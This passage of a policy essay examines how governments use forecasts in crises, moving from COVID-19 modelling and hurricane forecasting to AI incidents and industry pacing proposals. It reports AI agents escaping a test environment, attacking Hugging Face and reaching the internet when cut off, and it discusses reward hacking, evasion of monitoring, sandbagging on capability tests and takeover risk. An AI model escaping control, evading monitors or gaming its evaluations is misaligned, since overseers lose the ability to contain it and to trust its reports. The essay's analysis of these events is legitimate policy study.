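An AI system can build up a record of accuracy, but it can't offer the personal familiarity on which officials often relied, because it has no colleagues to vouch for it and no reputation to lose. It can answer follow-up questions, which would have helped officials who had only a website to consult in 2020. But a fluent explanation may not be the real reason for the number, so an official who finds it persuasive may still not know why the system chose 70% rather than 40%. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) mention in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* that forecasts with similar probabilities can come with different reasoning.

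Google's approach is easier to inspect because it produces ordinary code. The researchers read some of the programs to check that they matched their descriptions. Martinson and colleagues also had to guard against "reward hacking", in which a program gets a good score in a way its designers didn't intend. They used a different scoring scale to prevent it and had an AI judge check that programs followed the scientific theory they were supposed to use. A health department would need someone who could read the code, and few have such a person to spare in an emergency.

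AI forecasts would probably weaken accountability. Ferguson, Medley and Vallance had to explain their advice to a public inquiry. If a government relied on an AI forecast that proved badly wrong, the company that built the system could say it never advised a lockdown, and officials could say the system had an excellent record. Governments could avoid this by requiring a named scientist to approve each forecast before ministers see it, but that would bring back some of the delay.

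### Why thirty AI forecasts may be worth little more than one

SPI-M-O wanted any estimate to be based on at least three models. AI makes it easy to get thirty, but having more models helps less if they all make the same mistakes.

Suppose that each forecast's error has variance *s*², and that the errors of any two forecasts have correlation *r*. The sum of *n* errors contains *n* variances of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rs*². Averaging divides the sum by *n*, and so divides its variance by *n*²:

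variance of the average = [*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*²] / *n*² = *s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

More forecasts shrink the second term towards zero, but the first term, *r*, stays however many there are. For 30 forecasts:

| Correlation between errors | Variance of the average | Equivalent number of independent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03*s*² | 30 |
| 0.2 | 0.23*s*² | 4.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.61*s*² | 1.6 |
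| 0.8 | 0.81*s*² | 1.2 |

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured the correlation for three language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. It averaged 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for people. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts can't remove a bias they share.

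These were older models, and they answered without doing research. The measure also exaggerates how alike they are. Two people who say 50% to every question have perfectly correlated errors, because the same events surprise them both. Part of the 0.77 correlation comes from events being unpredictable, which adding forecasters could not change. But newer models may not be more independent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites research finding that more capable models have more closely correlated errors.

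Human modellers' forecasts also have correlated errors. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, Dudley and Eisenberg (2025) found an average correlation of about 0.60 between the errors of selected case-forecasting models in the US COVID-19 hub. Most of the teams used similar methods and the same surveillance data. At that level of correlation, 30 models are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones, so replacing them with AI would lose much less independence than the number of models suggests.

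A government can get better forecasts by combining models that differ. Aitchison and colleagues, who work for the AI forecasting company Mantic, tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 questions. The best combination used four of the models. Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy on its own, but leaving it out lowered the combination's score by about 1.7 points. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because those two made similar forecasts. The researchers chose the best combination using the same questions they scored it on, so the exact gains are uncertain.

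Adding forecasters indiscriminately can make a combined forecast worse. In the summer Metaculus tournament, the ten best bots were almost level with the Pros, but the combined forecast of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The weaker bots probably contributed more to that result than correlation between the bots' forecasts did.

Officials could mistake agreement among AI forecasts for evidence that the forecasts are right. Thirty forecasts that all put the chance of a hospital surge at about 10% would look like a strong consensus, but they may all be based on the same articles and fail to account for the same variant. The mistake would spread further if hospitals, governors and newspapers each consulted a different company's system and took the matching answers as independent confirmation. Spiro looked for signs that language models had already led Metaculus forecasters to make the same errors as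 the models and found none, though the test was too small to detect a modest effect.

### What hurricane forecasters have that health agencies lack

The US National Hurricane Center's experience shows that a government can start using AI forecasts quickly. In June 2025, the Center began working with an experimental Google DeepMind model trained partly on records of nearly 5,000 storms. That season, the model's average error in predicting a storm's position five days ahead was less than half that of the US government's main global weather model.

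The centre's forecasters used the model in important decisions. As Hurricane Melissa approached Jamaica in October 2025, the forecaster on duty wrote that about 40 of the model's 50 simulations showed a Category 5 storm, the strongest kind. The forecaster wasn't yet ready to predict that, because the storm's track was uncertain, but used the model to support an unusually bold forecast of rapid strengthening. Melissa struck Jamaica as a Category 5, as most of the simulations had shown. The forecaster had been slightly too cautious, but the public had one official forecast from people it already knew.

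The centre could adopt the model safely because it checks forecasts constantly. It issues a new one every six hours, learns within days how accurate it was, and publishes the errors of its own forecasts and of the main models every year. Health agencies have some of this checking. The American hubs score forecasts weekly, which is how Google could show in one winter that its model forecast well. But the United States had only about five large COVID-19 waves in the first two years, so there were few chances to test whether a model could predict the start of one. Epidemic forecasts are also harder to check because restrictions change the course of an epidemic, whereas evacuations don't change the path of a hurricane.

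Pandemic forecasting also lacks a human forecaster between the models and the officials who use them. Nobody at the CDC adjusts the influenza ensemble by hand. A duty forecaster could have pointed out in July 2021 that one model had predicted the Delta wave, or that a sudden drop in reported cases came from a delay in the data.

Hurricane and pandemic forecasts differ most in what happens after the warning. The National Hurricane Center normally issues a hurricane watch 48 hours before it expects dangerous winds and a warning 36 hours before. Coastal counties have already mapped their evacuation zones, and residents know what an order to leave means. Austin tried to build something similar for COVID-19 with its alert stages, and the city and the state ended up in court.

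Health agencies could copy the hurricane system most easily for hospital capacity, where they already score admissions forecasts and people mostly agree on the aim. More accurate forecasts won't lead to a similar procedure for lockdowns.

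## Would governments act on forecasts in a crisis caused by AI?

Epidemiologists can count patients and hurricane forecasters can count storms, but officials might have nothing comparable to count in a crisis caused by AI. The companies best placed to forecast its course would be the ones whose products had caused it.

### What officials would need to know

One possible crisis is a large cyberattack carried out with AI. Officials would have to decide which systems to disconnect and which hospitals or power companies to help first, so they would need to know how fast the attack would spread and when engineers would fix the flaw it exploited. This kind of crisis looks most like an epidemic, because investigators can count infected computers. But forecasts of an attack's spread can go out of date quickly. In May 2017, WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded payment, disrupted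 about a third of England's hospital trusts. A security researcher found a way to stop it the same day, so a forecast based on its growth that morning would soon have been far too high.

A model could also act outside its developer's control. In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped the closed environment where the company was testing them. Hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, another AI company, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). In a more serious case, officials would first need a nowcast of how many copies were running, on whose computers, and what they could reach. They would then need to know whether shutting down the developer's computers would end the problem.

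Finally, a new model might be far more capable than the last one, for example at designing weapons or at AI research. Officials deciding whether to delay its release would want a forecast of its capabilities before training ended. They would also need to know how soon other companies would catch up, because stopping one company gains time only until then.

### What forecasters would lack

COVID-19 forecasters complained about late data, but they had new numbers every day. Nobody publishes a daily count of AI systems misbehaving. In the two months after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed dozens more incidents, some affecting American and Australian government websites. A forecaster using the public record in August would have started from a count that was much too low. Outsiders can find some incidents, as the research firm Transluce did, but the companies keep most of the relevant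 records and test results private.

Forecasters can still extend trends in what AI can do. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods on past data and predicted that the best agents would solve 87% of the tasks in a standard software test by the start of 2026. The best published score at that time was about 81%. That forecast was good, but trends in AI also have turning points. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one capability score, found that the best score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. At about that time, companies put more effort into reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have underestimated progress over the next two years, much as epidemic models underestimated each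 new wave.

A capability score is also a poor guide to harm. Epidemiologists knew roughly what share of infections would require hospital care. No one knows how much a higher test score raises the chance of a successful attack, and there have been no large AI disasters from which to estimate this.

Officials might also have less time than they did in the pandemic. British ministers took ten days to move from doubting their plan to ordering a lockdown in March 2020, while software can copy itself in minutes. A weekly forecast reviewed by a committee would be useless in an attack that lasted a day, though it could help with a jump in AI capability that took months to affect the world.

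Pandemic modellers had reputations to protect, but AI companies also have a commercial interest in the technology they make forecasts about. A company that forecasts dangerous capabilities may be giving an honest warning, advertising its product or asking for rules that would hurt its rivals. A company that forecasts no danger has an equally obvious commercial motive. Academics and non-profit groups have less money at stake, though many depend on the companies for access to AI models.

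Officials could ask AI systems for forecasts instead, since the best ones now do about as well as top human forecasters on ordinary questions. But most of these systems are built on models from the few companies whose products might have caused the crisis. If officials suspected that a model was evading control, they could hardly rely on its estimate of the risk.

### How far the experts disagree

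In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). Later that month, in a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil said there was about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). Erdil's median estimate for the full automation of work was 2040. Patel, who had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, had recently come to expect AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

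The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks a panel of more than 300 experts for forecasts. In results published in November 2025, the average expert gave a 23% chance that AI would progress rapidly by 2030, compressing years of research into days or weeks, and a 28% chance that it would progress slowly and remain a useful assistant. The experts gave the remaining chance, about half, to something in between. The experts answered before the advances of 2026, so some would probably give different numbers now.

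These forecasts are hard to compare because they are about different events. Erdil's 20% is the chance of very capable AI, not of a disaster. If that forecast is right and such AI has a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk from that route is 2%. Christiano was talking about the catastrophe itself, but "high" could mean 15% or 60%.

Officials could look at this range and conclude that the experts don't know. But as with the hospital manager's beds, what matters is whether the disagreement crosses the threshold for a particular measure. The cost-loss rule needs one change here, because most measures against AI risk would prevent only part of the loss. If a measure prevents a share *e* of the loss, it is worth taking when

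*p* > *C* / (*e* × *L*)

In an invented example, the loss would be 1,000 billion:

| Measure | Cost | Share of the loss prevented | Act if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must report escapes | 1 billion | 5% | 2% |
| All countries halt the largest training runs for six months | 100 billion | 25% | 40% |
| One country halts them alone | 100 billion | 10% | 100% |

An expert who puts the risk at 5% and one who puts it at 50% should both support compulsory reporting, but they will disagree about the international halt. Neither should support the halt by one country, whatever the forecast, because it costs as much as it could possibly save. When considering an expensive measure, officials need good estimates of its effect at least as much as they need forecasts of the danger. British ministers had the same need in December 2021.

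The rule is less helpful when the possible loss is human extinction, because almost any cost looks small by comparison and even a tiny probability seems to justify almost anything. A minister would be right to distrust that argument, especially when the probability comes from judgement rather than a record of past events, but this is no reason to refuse cheap precautions.

### What prompted the decisions of 2026

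The most forceful government decision came on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, the maker of Claude, withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The Lawfare analysis *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although an executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

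The public record does not show whether a forecast, a test result or an incident prompted the Commerce Department's order. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information. The models already existed, so officials could have acted on tests of the models' capabilities rather than on a forecast. They may also have had other motives, since the government was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military uses of the company's models. Outsiders know far less about this decision than about the British lockdown, for which a public inquiry obtained the relevant emails.

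On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two main reasons for the pause: the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might cross the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack skills in the company's safety rules.

The attack seems to have mattered more than the threshold finding in OpenAI's decision to pause training. The company discovered the attack on 20 July and paused training later that month, but did not determine until 7 August that Astra might have reached the threshold. That finding led the company to begin monitoring every use of Astra with tools. It did not cancel the model, which was on the market by 11 September.

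The second pause also followed an incident, on 20 September, in which an agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI said it would resume after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the system further by attacking it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October.

*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report published by KQED, gives a slightly different impression. It places the decision to pause training a few hours after OpenAI disclosed, on Friday 25 September, that it was reviewing several incidents involving federal websites, and it mentions pressure from lawmakers and experts. If OpenAI's dates are right, the pause began before that disclosure, so the agent's escape is the more likely cause. But the dates come from OpenAI, which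 would prefer to seem to have acted out of caution rather than under pressure.

OpenAI had been thinking about slowing down before the September escape. On 8 September, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped the whole industry would slow down. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman, the chief executive, then raised the possibility of a voluntary pause with rival companies at a staff meeting. So expectations about future models were part of the discussion, but training did not stop until an agent escaped. It is harder to judge how much a slowdown in training would have cost OpenAI because the company was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month service.

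Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic and OpenAI both had a rough idea of where AI was heading, but only OpenAI's agents had attacked somebody.

### Limits agreed in advance

AI companies already have triggers of a kind. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says some developers' safety rules list capabilities that would be intolerable without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons. To test for this capability, a developer can have novices attempt a simulation of the main steps with and without the model and compare their success rates.

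OpenAI's monitoring includes a much faster trigger. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Uncertainty therefore leads to a pause, whereas in March 2020 British modellers had to show that the existing plan would fail before ministers would change it. However, pausing one test is much less disruptive than closing a country's schools.

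In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits for the whole industry. Pachocki argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that companies should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The measurement comes from the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of 25%, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Lower values of either mean better predictions and usually a more capable model.

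Under the proposal, companies would agree on a level of perplexity and promise not to go below it until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. The limit cannot work as a trigger until somebody fills in those details.

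Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but objected to using loss alone as the limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the numbers behind Kaplan's first objection, which is that loss does not register what a model gains from reinforcement learning:

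| OpenAI model | Loss | Anthropic's overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

Kaplan's first objection is that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. The second is that a company could avoid the limit, with almost no downside, by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. The third is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways.

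Austin's alert stages avoided the second problem because hospitals had little reason to misreport admissions, whereas the AI companies would be measuring themselves. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Several measures are harder to game than one, but a company could still make its model underperform on a capability test, and outsiders would struggle to check how much AI was speeding up its research.

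A flawed cap might still slow AI progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that among models anyone can download, capability at a given perplexity rose 52% as fast as capability at the frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading companies, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would, because companies under a cap would put all their effort into methods it didn't restrict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several, which is close to Kaplan's position.

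### Is COVID-19 a good guide?

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, was one of the first to draw lessons from the pandemic for AI. *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020) responds to the hope that gradual progress in AI will give governments time to learn from smaller problems, notice warning signs and agree that the danger is serious. Krakovna argues that COVID-19 offered all of these opportunities and most governments wasted them. Western countries had at least a month's warning from China but did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. Many people were still comparing the virus to flu in March.

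Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022) that if a pandemic that killed millions could not get governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, a smaller AI disaster would not get them to control AI. The United States did restrict federal funding for some of that research, but not until May 2025, five years after the pandemic began.

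Sammy Martin was more hopeful in *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* (2020), pointing out that governments and the public reacted very strongly once the danger was close. The British record supports both Krakovna and Martin, since ministers did little with projections of mass death in February but ordered people to stay at home in March. A late but strong reaction is good enough only if the damage can still be limited by then, which was possible with COVID-19 but might not be with an AI model that had copied itself widely.

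A crisis caused by AI would differ from the pandemic in ways that could make governments less or more likely to act on forecasts. Everyone wanted less of the virus, but companies, users and armies want more capable AI, so the pressure to ignore a warning would start earlier and come from more powerful people. However, AI capability could rise gradually over years, giving governments far longer to prepare than they had in early 2020. A government would also need the cooperation of only a few companies to stop the largest training runs in its country, whereas a lockdown needed tens of millions of people to stay at home.

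This last difference makes governments more likely to act on a forecast than they were in the pandemic, because ministers could restrict a training run without closing schools. The Commerce Department showed in June that a government can take a model off the market. A model already in wide use would be harder to withdraw for long, since its users would notice at once. Forecasts are therefore most likely to matter before a release, when officials can ask for a delay. Once people rely on a model, governments will probably wait for an incident before withdrawing it.
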